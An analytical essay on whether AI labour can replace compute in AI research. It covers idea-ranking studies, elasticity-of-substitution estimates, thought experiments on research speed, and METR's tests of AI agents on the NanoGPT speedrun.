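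The scoring rule makes these percentages look worse than they are. The researchers asked the model about each pair twice, with the order of the methods swapped, and counted the answer as correct only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, not 50%. A score of 52% under this rule suggests some skill, although Wen, Si and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing.

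They also recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 of the pairs. The experts had published 19 papers on average and spent about nine minutes on each prediction. The majority vote of the five experts was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), while the fine-tuned system was right for 29 (64.4%). Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic raises the human score to 27 (60%), but this overstates the experts' accuracy because the best experts were identified from their results on the same 45 pairs.

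The system probably has real skill on these topics, because random guessing would get 29 or more of the 45 pairs right only about 4% of the time. But a difference of seven pairs is small, so how far the system is ahead of experts is very uncertain. The experts' result is more striking, because they did no better than chance. Their agreement with each other is also weak evidence of a shared understanding of what works. Wen, Si and colleagues report that individual experts agreed with the majority of their group 75% of the time, but five people guessing at random would agree with their own majority 69% of the time.

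In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) got a similar result with a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on most of them. It scored 77.1% under the same strict rule, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. Its accuracy was 71% on pairs with similar results and about 85% on pairs with larger differences.

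The small model did much worse on unfamiliar subjects. On leaderboards outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 46%, the same as GPT-5. The best of several variants scored 49% on those leaderboards and 67% on the pairs from Wen, Si and colleagues. Guessing would score 25%, so some of what the models learned carries over. But the best variant often gave empty reasons for its choices, such as that one method was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

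Leaderboards are also a less reliable source of comparisons than single papers, because their entries may differ in model size or training data. Wen, Si and colleagues avoided comparisons between papers for this reason. A model trained on leaderboard pairs could learn which ideas tend to appear in large systems rather than which ideas work. The main training and test sets also cover the same years, so the 77.1% doesn't measure how well the model would predict the results of later research.

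Both experiments rely mostly on published methods, but most of the seed ideas on a laboratory's list won't work, and researchers seldom write papers about ideas that fail. Bad ideas may be easier to recognise than the weaker of two decent ones, or they may look just as plausible on paper. We therefore can't use the 77% from these experiments to read the number of improvements off the table above.

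Wen, Si and colleagues also tested their system on unpublished ideas. An earlier project had collected 35 new ways of prompting language models, about half from an AI system and half from experts, and researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. The system correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Wen, Si and colleagues don't report what share of the new ideas beat their baselines, so a simple rule such as always predicting that the baseline wins might have done as well.

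This is the most realistic of the tests, but also one of the smallest, and it concerns methods that need no training runs. None of these experiments measured whether predictions save compute in pretraining research, where tests use the most of it. Mule and colleagues say they haven't yet shown how well their model would work for shortlisting ideas in actual research.

### Research taste

Predicting the winner of a given pair is only part of what researchers call taste. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that taste and judgement include knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. The company considers people still better at this than its models, but reports that the gap is narrowing.

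Anthropic looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each of 129 sessions, it found a moment when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed several Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the researcher or the model had chosen better. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026.

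Anthropic warns that this comparison isn't fair, because it selected moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If researchers chose badly at one moment in five, a model with these two success rates would make a better suggestion 0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20% = 29% of the time. For the model to be better more than half the time, researchers would have to choose badly at more than two thirds of moments.

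The rise from 51% to 64% in about five months is more informative than either figure alone, since both models were tested on the same moments. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so we don't know whether they would have worked. The judge also knew how the session had ended, which would make a researcher's detour look worse and a successful choice look better than they did at the time. Working out why a run crashes is also a different skill from choosing which of 1,000 architectures to test.

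Anthropic also argues that taste may matter less than people think. It says breakthroughs such as the Transformer are years apart, and most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Progress would then depend mainly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. That would make experiment compute more important, because a laboratory that chooses less well needs more tests per improvement. Anthropic already reports that employees using its models produce far more new ideas, tools and projects than it can pursue. Weitzman would have expected this, although the company isn't referring only to training methods.

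### Ideas unlike anything tested before

A model that learns from past results will probably be most accurate about ideas similar to those already tested. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews evidence that AI can concentrate research where data is plentiful, which economists call the streetlight effect. In drug development, AI has helped most with moderately novel drugs. The paper cites Hao and colleagues, who found that scientists using AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied narrowed by 4.6%. But AI can also open up neglected subjects. After AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, became available, researchers did more work on proteins whose structure had been unknown.

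Bazzichi and colleagues suggest that competition could push companies towards familiar ideas even if AI handles unfamiliar ones well. In their model, a company chooses how different the ideas it combines are. Combinations of very different ideas fail more often but bring larger gains when they succeed. AI makes these combinations easier, but it also helps competitors overtake each success sooner, which reduces what it earns. Beyond a certain level of automation, companies may therefore return to smaller, safer improvements. This theoretical result holds only under particular conditions, but AI companies do copy each other's methods quickly.

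If a laboratory trained a predictor on its own small experiments, the predictor would reproduce those experiments' errors about what works at larger scale. A method that helps at frontier scale but looks useless below 1/10 of that scale would get a low score, so the laboratory would never run the large test that could correct the score.

To learn what kinds of good ideas its predictor rejects, a lab could reserve some tests for ideas chosen at random, but this is slow when testing capacity is short. If the lab used 2 of its 20 monthly tests this way and 2% of random ideas worked, it would find one improvement every 25 months on average, and it would need many to see a pattern. With ten times the chips and the same division of tests, it would find one every two and a half months.

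## Estimates of how far thinking can replace compute

Researchers can get more progress from the same chips by choosing better ideas, shrinking their experiments, stopping them sooner and writing faster code. Economists summarise all these options in one number, the elasticity of substitution (σ). Depending on σ, unlimited AI labour could double the speed of research or increase it without limit.

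### A ceiling on progress

The usual formula is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is compute, L is cognitive labour and α is the weight of compute. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). With today's values of Y, K and L set to 1, L = 10 means ten times today's labour.

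When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so with compute fixed at K = 1, the pace approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (α = 0.5) and ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83), the ceiling is 0.5^(−5) = 32 times today's pace. The next table also uses equal weights.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
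| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 1,000 | none |

With ten times the labour, the pace is almost the same whether ρ is −0.2 or 0. Davidson thinks the difference stays small until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high, because the two paces already differ by a factor of three at 1,000 times the labour and by a factor of 16 at 100,000 times.

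The ceiling also depends heavily on α. If a company spends its research budget as efficiently as possible, α equals compute's share of that budget. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that this share is between 59% and 75% for leading laboratories. With ρ = −0.2, a share of 59% would lower the ceiling from 32 to about 14, and a share of 75% would lower it to about 4.

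The ceiling resembles the limit in Weitzman's formula, H × π(J/H), where extra ideas eventually add nothing. In fact, the CES function with a negative ρ is a special case of that formula. Suppose π(x) = [a + b × x^ρ]^(1/ρ), where b is positive and a is at least 1, so that the chance of success never exceeds 1. Multiplying by H gives

H × π(J/H) = [a × H^ρ + b × J^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This π starts at zero, with a finite slope of b^(1/ρ) there, and has diminishing returns. As ideas become abundant, discoveries approach a ceiling of b^(1/ρ) × J. If ρ rises to 0, this slope becomes infinite and the ceiling disappears. So asking whether σ is below 1 is much like asking how much researchers can learn from a very small amount of effort on each idea.

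This reading of the CES function treats cognitive labour as the supply of ideas and compute as the budget for testing them. But J also includes people's work on tests, so labour can do more than lengthen the list of ideas. That is a reason to expect a higher ceiling than the simple comparison suggests.

### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the purchases of AI companies. They assume that each company buys the cheapest mix of compute and labour that gives it the research it wants. This implies

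ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

where K is now research compute, L the number of employees, w the wage and r the price of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company with σ = 0.5 buys 3.2 times as much compute per employee, so it spends less on compute than before. With σ = 2, it buys 100 times as much and spends ten times more.

Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Google's DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, but the periods they list add up to only 25. They took staff numbers from the business database PitchBook, and training compute and chip rental prices from Epoch AI. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018, and from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites for the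 other companies and years.

They compare each company with itself over time and estimate that σ is 2.58. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 when they simulate errors in the data. At that value of σ, compute and labour would replace each other easily, and unlimited labour would speed up research without limit.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

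E = x × (research compute) / (training compute)

The factor x accounts for the savings from small-scale proxies. With this input, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of experiments grows with it.

### Why the same data give opposite answers

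Compute became much cheaper during this period, but frontier training runs grew so fast that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. To reproduce the pattern with invented numbers, suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, a frontier run uses 1,000 times as much compute as before, and companies buy 100 times as much research compute per employee.

| Input | Change in price | Change in quantity per employee | Implied σ |
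|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10 times cheaper | 100 times as much | 2 |
| Frontier-sized experiments | 100 times more expensive | One tenth as many | 0.5 |

Spending per employee rises tenfold in both rows because they describe the same spending. When companies spend more on something, they are probably using it to replace other inputs if its price has fallen, but probably can't do without it if its price has risen.

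The disagreement is about whether useful tests have to grow with the frontier. Raw compute would be the right input if researchers could always test an idea on a small model of fixed size, while the number of near-frontier experiments would be the right input if they always needed, say, 1% of a frontier run. Many optimizer and data comparisons work at small scale, but some of the largest past improvements became more important as compute grew. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats such scale-dependent improvements as a compute bottleneck in their own right. The right input is probably somewhere between the two, and it may differ between kinds of research.

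Whitfill and Wu give a statistical reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changes completely. But they consider the data for raw compute somewhat better.

### The assumed ratio and other weaknesses

The weakest part of the data is research compute. None of the four companies publishes it, so Whitfill and Wu substitute a third of each company's training compute. Even if the true ratio of research to training compute were 4:1, the substitution would not affect the estimates as long as the ratio stayed constant. If it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the one for frontier experiments could be badly wrong.

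A constant ratio means that every company could run the same number of frontier-sized experiments each year. Differences in experiments per employee then come only from the number of employees, so the data contain no direct evidence of how companies adjust their experiments. The frontier version explains 98% of the variation in research compute per employee, compared with 86% for raw compute. This better fit is partly built in, because research compute is calculated as a third of training compute, which the frontier version also uses as an explanatory variable.

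If research compute in the invented example had grown ten times more slowly than training compute, companies would have bought only ten times as much compute per employee, and a hundredth as many frontier-sized experiments. Both rows of the table would then give σ = 1. A change in the ratio of research compute to training compute could therefore remove the contradiction, and nobody outside the companies has observed that ratio over time.

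Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with other samples and prices. With DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, σ was 2.30 for raw compute and −0.01 for frontier experiments. With only the data from 2020 onwards, the estimates were 1.49 and −0.77, but the standard error on 1.49 was about 0.65, so the true value could easily be below 1.

One of their checks gives a different result, although they describe all of them as similar. When they calculated compute prices differently, σ for raw compute fell to 0.89, which makes compute and labour complements. With equal weights, the ceiling would still be about 325 times today's pace, and the estimate is only about one standard error below 1. Even the raw-compute version therefore doesn't clearly show that labour can replace compute without limit.

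The frontier estimate is also less precise than it first appears. With the larger standard error, the usual 95% range for σ extends to about 0.7. Labour adds nothing at σ = 0 but could make research about five times as fast at σ = 0.7.

The headcounts also include sales and operations staff, and the model treats all employees as equally able. Other factors, such as better research tools that make each employee more productive, may affect both wages and compute purchases. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using local wages for skilled workers, which an AI company hardly affects, and got estimates of 2.77 and 0.13. They acknowledge that data from four companies over a few years can't settle the question.

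### Davidson's case for a higher ceiling

Before this attempt, people who expected a compute bottleneck had to use estimates of σ from other industries. Davidson quotes an Epoch AI article that used a σ of 0.7, estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With equal weights, that value limits AI research to about six times its present pace. Davidson puts economic estimates of ρ between roughly −1.2 and −0.15, which gives ceilings from 2 to 100 times the present pace, but thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

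One reason is that the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by only about a factor of two in manufacturing studies, while automated research could change it by a factor of a million. The CES function treats σ as constant for mathematical convenience, and nobody has tested whether it stays constant over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust the ceilings, but it doesn't show whether they are too low or too high.

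The studies also measure what happens when a factory gets more workers, rather than cleverer or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was a factor of six. That exceeds the ceiling of 5.7 for ρ = −0.4, even without adding researchers or going beyond human ability. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but accepting them means rejecting either the manufacturing figure or the equal weights.

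Substitution may become easier with time. If a factory doubles its workforce overnight, the new workers get in each other's way, but managers can later reorganise production around them. Davidson cites a hypothesis by Jones that this is why long-run estimates of σ are closer to 1. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work in days or weeks, but they would still have to wait for experiments to finish, so they might not find the best way to work that quickly.

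Davidson also mentions an extreme case, which he credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. With unlimited labour, AI systems could do the arithmetic of a training run through reasoning alone, so thinking could in principle replace all experiments. Davidson doesn't consider this practical. A large model needs billions of operations to write one token, so doing a single multiplication this way would use far more compute than the multiplication itself.

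Davidson's most direct argument is against the low ceilings. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as optimising every part of the training software, he finds a maximum below 10 times today's pace implausible. But this argument uses intuition about the ceiling to choose ρ, so the formula adds no independent evidence. Forethought's five interviewees also gave guesses that allow lower values of ρ than Davidson's argument does. They guessed that 900 times the labour would give a speedup of 2 to 20 times. With equal weights, that range fits any ρ from −1 to about −0.07, which covers nearly the whole range of the economic estimates.

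His last argument is that the CES function with a negative ρ describes a process that needs both inputs, whereas AI research has several routes to progress, and one that needs little compute may be enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists some candidates, including better extrapolation from small experiments, a shift to approaches that use less compute, and algorithms that researchers can find without experiments. The list is plausible, but a route that needs little compute may also bring smaller improvements. For example, work on inference is easy to test but can't replace a better pretraining method.

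Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware, despite compute bottlenecks.

### Bob, the abacus and the slow aliens

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's note *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* imagined a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as able as a typical employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. Someone in that world could use ρ = −0.4 to calculate that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about four times as fast as Bob, yet existing companies are obviously much faster than that. By the same reasoning, a company whose only computer was a man with an abacus could conclude that modern chips would hardly help.

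Davidson replied that the calculation is valid only if both inputs are useful at the starting point. Bob can't use the chips he has, so more of them would barely help him. The formula supports this reply. If a real laboratory has 1,000 researchers, Bob supplies 1/10,000 of its labour. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights today, his pace would be about 1/1,900 of the laboratory's. A ceiling of 5.7 times today's pace is therefore more than 10,000 times Bob's pace.

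The commenter's historical argument is a stronger objection to a low σ for raw compute. Compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while labour grew by three or four. Suppose the two were in balance at the start and the ratio of compute to labour then rose 10,000-fold. With ρ = −0.4, doubling compute now would speed up progress by only about 1.5%. Companies that spend billions on research compute evidently expect more than that. Davidson found this argument compelling.

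This argument works less well against a low σ for near-frontier experiments, because their number hasn't grown like that. Davidson guesses that it fell slightly over the decade, since training runs grew faster than the compute available for experiments. In his note, he used this decline to argue that such experiments can't be a bottleneck, because algorithmic progress would otherwise have slowed. But a commenter pointed out that the number of experiments at a single company may have stayed the same. A laboratory that spends 100 times as much on each model can still put half its training compute into 500 experiments at 1/1000 of full size.

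A reply in the forum discussion *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* illustrates why the size of experiments might matter. If the supply of chips had grown as it did, but nobody had been allowed to run an experiment larger than AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, the additional chips would probably have stopped helping at some point. Researchers could have run millions of small experiments without finding out what large models can do.

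In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare imaginary companies with the same total compute but different staff. They argue that if a company with fewer researchers and less time would make much less progress, one with many automated researchers should make much more. The commenter on Davidson's note made a similar comparison with aliens who think ten times more slowly than people, and whose best researcher is only as good as the median technical employee at OpenAI. If the aliens would make progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI, then staff who are correspondingly faster and better than OpenAI's should make progress at least ten times faster.

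A low σ implies that this symmetry does not hold. With ρ = −0.4, a hundredth of today's labour cuts the pace to 1/26 of today's, while a hundred times today's labour multiplies it by only 3.9. Someone who believes in a low ceiling can therefore agree that the aliens would be very slow. The comparison is still useful, because that person must then explain why the returns to better staff should fall so soon above the level of today's employees. Part of the explanation could be that today's methods suit today's mix of people and chips, so a company with far more or far less labour per chip would do badly at first.

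Davidson considers the aliens the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, for a different reason. If they had far more chips than they could use, more compute should not help them. He finds this implausible, because they could automate the search for designs or run every experiment at large scale. Evolution produced intelligence with almost no thinking and a huge number of trials. But this argument is mainly evidence against a σ close to zero. With ρ = −0.4 and a tenth of today's labour, doubling the number of experiments would still make progress 20% faster, compared with 38% today.

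### A limit that applies only to compute

The CES function treats its inputs symmetrically, so with ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, unlimited compute with today's staff would also speed up progress by at most 5.7 times. This limit is hard to believe if computers can search without much human help.

The same commenter therefore suggested an asymmetric model, in which more compute always brings faster progress but the benefit of more labour has a maximum. The comment gives no formula, but a simple example is

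Y = √K × 10L/(L + 9)

Today's compute (K), labour (L) and pace of progress (Y) are all set to 1. A hundred times the labour raises the pace 9.2 times, and even unlimited labour raises it only tenfold. A hundred times the compute also raises it tenfold, and more compute raises it further. A company with a hundredth of today's labour would progress at about 1/90 of today's pace, so Bob and the aliens would be slow under this model too.

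Such a maximum could arise if people eventually can't improve an experiment's design, and if many small experiments teach less than a few large ones. More compute would still help because the same staff could run larger experiments. This fits the earlier observation that large experiments take less skill to interpret. In Weitzman's model, by contrast, an economy with too few ideas can't make more discoveries by spending more on testing.

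The commenter found it odd that, in the model, extra labour eventually becomes worthless if compute and labour grow together for long enough, however much compute there is. Davidson found this less strange, because frontier runs grow along with compute. An experiment a billion times smaller than a frontier run may teach researchers nothing, so they can't keep using spare labour by running more and smaller experiments. Both doubted that this limit would appear before progress was ten times as fast.

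If the asymmetric model is right, compute is the only input that can permanently hold back a laboratory with automated researchers. But the model was designed to reconcile intuitions about imaginary companies, and nobody has fitted it to data. At today's levels of labour, a maximum of 10 would be almost indistinguishable from a maximum of 1,000.

### What an experiment would have to measure

Newer work has not resolved the dispute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models how far AI can replace human labour but leaves a full treatment of experiment compute to later research.

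In 2025, Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. This would avoid the main problem with the company data, where prices, staff and training runs all changed together. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that laboratories randomise labour as well as compute. As cheaper alternatives, it suggests varying AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

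The answers would help to identify the binding constraint, but a doubling is too small to reveal the ceiling. Suppose doubling both inputs doubles progress, and the weights are equal. Doubling only the researchers then raises progress by 41% if ρ is 0, by 40% if it is −0.2 and by 38% if it is −0.4. No manager could tell these apart, although the ceiling ranges from less than 6 times today's pace to infinity. With a hundred times the labour, the pace would be 10, 6 or 3.9 times today's for the same values of ρ, which a good trial might distinguish. Only AI labour makes an increase that large affordable. The trial would also have to last long enough for teams to learn to use so much help, or it would underestimate σ.

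Laboratories are already making such changes without a controlled trial. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became cheaper relative to labour, but AI systems are now making some kinds of labour cheaper relative to experiments. This change in relative prices could provide a new test of σ. Outsiders would need to know how much algorithmic progress OpenAI got in return, and what the starting share was. Growth from 0.01% to 1% would barely reduce the compute left for experiments, while growth from 0.5% to 50% would take up half of all research compute.

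## What automated researchers have shown so far

Outsiders see little of what AI agents do inside the laboratories. An agent is an AI system that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a code editor and chips. But on public research problems, anyone can measure what agents spend and find. In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, measured both for the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

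The contest fixes the chips (eight H100s) and the loss the model has to reach, but participants can change almost everything else about the training method. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 90 seconds.

### Six agents with $10,000 each

METR tested six AI models, all starting from record 78, a method from March 2026 that took 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its thinking and experiments. It had continuous access to four machines with eight H100s each and could test a change any number of times. Run times vary by chance, so whenever an agent claimed progress, the researchers later reran its solution at least 40 times.

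The researchers also estimated what the same progress costs when people make it. Two of the contest's most prolific participants said they spent about 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1%. The researchers also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, and settled on 16 hours per 1%. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, each 1% costs $2,400, which they rounded to $2,500.

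The six records took an average of 24 hours each, but the true time may be twice as high. The estimate leaves out about 500 more hours that one participant had spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas, or about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records.

An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as people would for the same money. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero, because their apparent gains disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs. An agent that tries hundreds of changes and keeps the fastest result will look successful even if none of the changes work. If 650 useless changes each had a random measurement error of 0.3%, the luckiest would typically look about 0.9% faster.

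The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final gain of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. The highest horizon, $3,300, would pay for 22 hours of a person's work.

METR also calculated these two models' horizons under other assumptions about what people pay for a 1% gain. At the horizon, an agent's percentage gain equals its budget divided by that cost, so we can work out each agent's gain at different budgets.

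| Human cost of 1% | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Its gain at that budget | Horizon of GPT-5.5 | Its gain at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Both agents made nearly all their progress with the first few thousand dollars. GPT-5.5's budget quadrupled between the last two rows, but its gain hardly changed. (The $14,400 for Opus 4.8 is more than an agent could spend, so it probably assumes that the final gain would have stayed the same.)

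Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its set-up was partly responsible, since agents with constant access to so many chips ran experiments wastefully. But it doubts that cheaper runs would have raised the maximum speedup, and the table supports this. If experiments had been free and Opus 4.8 had reached its final gain of 1.44% for a fifth of the money, people could still have matched that gain for 1.44 × $2,500 = $3,600. The horizon would have risen only from $3,300 to $3,600. The maximum speedup therefore seems to have depended on which improvements the agents could find.

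People needed far less compute. The two participants spent $3,000 to $4,000 each on chips for a total of 25 records, or about $280 per record. Their time cost about $3,600 per record, so compute was roughly 7% of the total cost. One of them told the researchers that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

We would expect this when each test takes so little compute. A speedrun test uses eight chips for roughly a minute and a half, or about 11 chip-minutes. A participant with one rented chip can try most ideas, while a laboratory testing a pretraining method near frontier scale needs thousands of chips. The speedrun therefore shows what limits agents when testing capacity is plentiful, but it doesn't measure how often laboratories have plentiful capacity.

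### What the agents changed

GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the training code, most of which combined different values of the same few settings. It found its best idea, a faster way to load the training text, by measuring how long each part of a training step took. Most of Opus 4.8's gain came from shortening the training schedule and giving more of it to the final stage, in which the model trains on longer passages.

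METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to judge these changes. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of them, but the acceptable changes produced only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, or improvements of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. The maintainer rejected some changes as too fragile, such as one that stopped updating part of the network just before it reached the target loss. Many of the other changes were "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less likely to help with other models.

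In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) found four speedrun records, from late 2025 and early 2026, that the official history credits jointly to an AI agent and a person. Specialised teams had built all four agents for this kind of research. One agent, Station, discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, unnoticed, for months. None of the four agents contributed a new idea on the level of the Muon optimizer, which a participant invented for the speedrun.

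According to the same analysis, it would be premature to conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people. Four recent human records picked at random might look much the same, and nobody disclosed how much compute the agents used or how many attempts failed. Shallow changes can also be valuable. Changes rated shallow or moderate in the analysis, such as switching to a newer software library, together made training 21 times as fast. All the changes combined made it 31 times as fast, so the shallow and moderate ones account for 89% of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

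### The apple-picking model

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why an agent might do well at first and then stop improving. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while agents can reach only the lower branches but pick faster than people for the same money.

Let λ be the share of apples within the agents' reach, x_H and x_A the money spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which they find apples. The share of apples left on the tree is then

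λ × e^(−r_H × x_H − r_A × x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H × x_H)

The first term represents the low apples, which both people and agents can pick. The second represents the high apples, which only people can pick, so if people do nothing, it stays at 1 − λ however much agents spend.

For example, suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them five times as fast as people do (r_A = 0.5 and r_H = 0.1 per $1,000).

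| Budget | Share picked by agents alone | Share picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 16% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 25% | 18% |
| $4,000 | 35% | 33% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 86% |

Agents lead up to an expenditure horizon of about $4,400. An agent finds 25% of the available improvements with the first $2,000 and only another 9% with the next $2,000, so running it twice doesn't double the result.

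A sensible buyer would switch to people well before the horizon, as soon as the next dollar does more in their hands. Cunningham and Shetty show that this happens when spending on agents reaches

(1 / r_A) × ln[λ × (r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) × r_H)]

In the example this is 2 × ln(0.16 / 0.06), or about $2,000. After that the money should go to people, who remove the same percentage of the remaining apples per dollar as before, so the gain from the agents is a one-time gain.

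Progress jumps again when a new generation of agents can find improvements that earlier agents could not. Total progress might still look smooth, because companies release new models often and human discoveries can enable agents to find further improvements. Cunningham and Shetty also write that, for the process to sustain itself, each doubling of the agents' ability would have to let them find enough improvements to more than double the next generation's ability.

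The model fits the speedrun results fairly well. It also predicts that agents will find less where other agents have already worked. Record 78 included some changes made by agents, which may partly explain why the measured horizons were so short. From a loose reading of the evidence in early 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated in one passage that an agent's contribution was worth about a week of human work, and in another about a month. The $3,300 horizon is shorter, at less than three working days.

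Six runs on one problem can't show that the ceiling is the same on other problems, and newer models may already have raised it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the tests did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Anthropic says that Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and checks its work more reliably, which should help in a contest like this.

In Weitzman's terms, an agent that has picked the low apples has run out of seed ideas it can recognise or produce, even though many exist. In the fixed-cost formula, h × min(H, J/c), its own H is smaller than the number of tests its budget allows, so a larger J adds nothing. The apple-picking model leaves out the cost of experiments, but Cunningham and Shetty suggest that it affects how high agents can reach. They expect agents to do worse in pretraining, where testing a change at scale is slow and expensive. Agents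 can reach higher by trial and error only if each trial is cheap. Where trials are expensive, agents that seem to lack good ideas may instead lack the compute to test them.

Thinking can replace trials only where the results of different methods follow a pattern, as Cunningham (2025) also argues in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*. The speedrun has enough of a pattern for people to make steady progress. From record 19 onwards, each 1% speedup took them about 16 hours, even as training became more than twice as fast.

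### Hundreds of five-minute tests

Other agents more clearly rely on trying many changes. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published the results of autoresearch, an agent that changes the training code of a small language model and trains the model for about five minutes on one H100. According to Cunningham and Shetty, the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that worked together. Those changes reduced the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by about 11%.

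About 3% of the 700 tests found an improvement. The tests took about 58 chip-hours in total, or 3 chip-hours per improvement. If the chip ran at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, around 40% of its maximum, one test took 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The whole search would have used about twice as much compute as all the models trained for the original Transformer paper, and less than 1/100,000 of the low estimate for GPT-4o.

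GPT-5.5 tried almost as many variants in the speedrun and gained only 1%. The two results use different measures, but different starting points probably explain much of the gap. Karpathy had tuned his own code and missed these changes, while dozens of people had spent two years competing to improve the speedrun method. A laboratory's main training method is probably more like the speedrun method, since many researchers have already worked on it.

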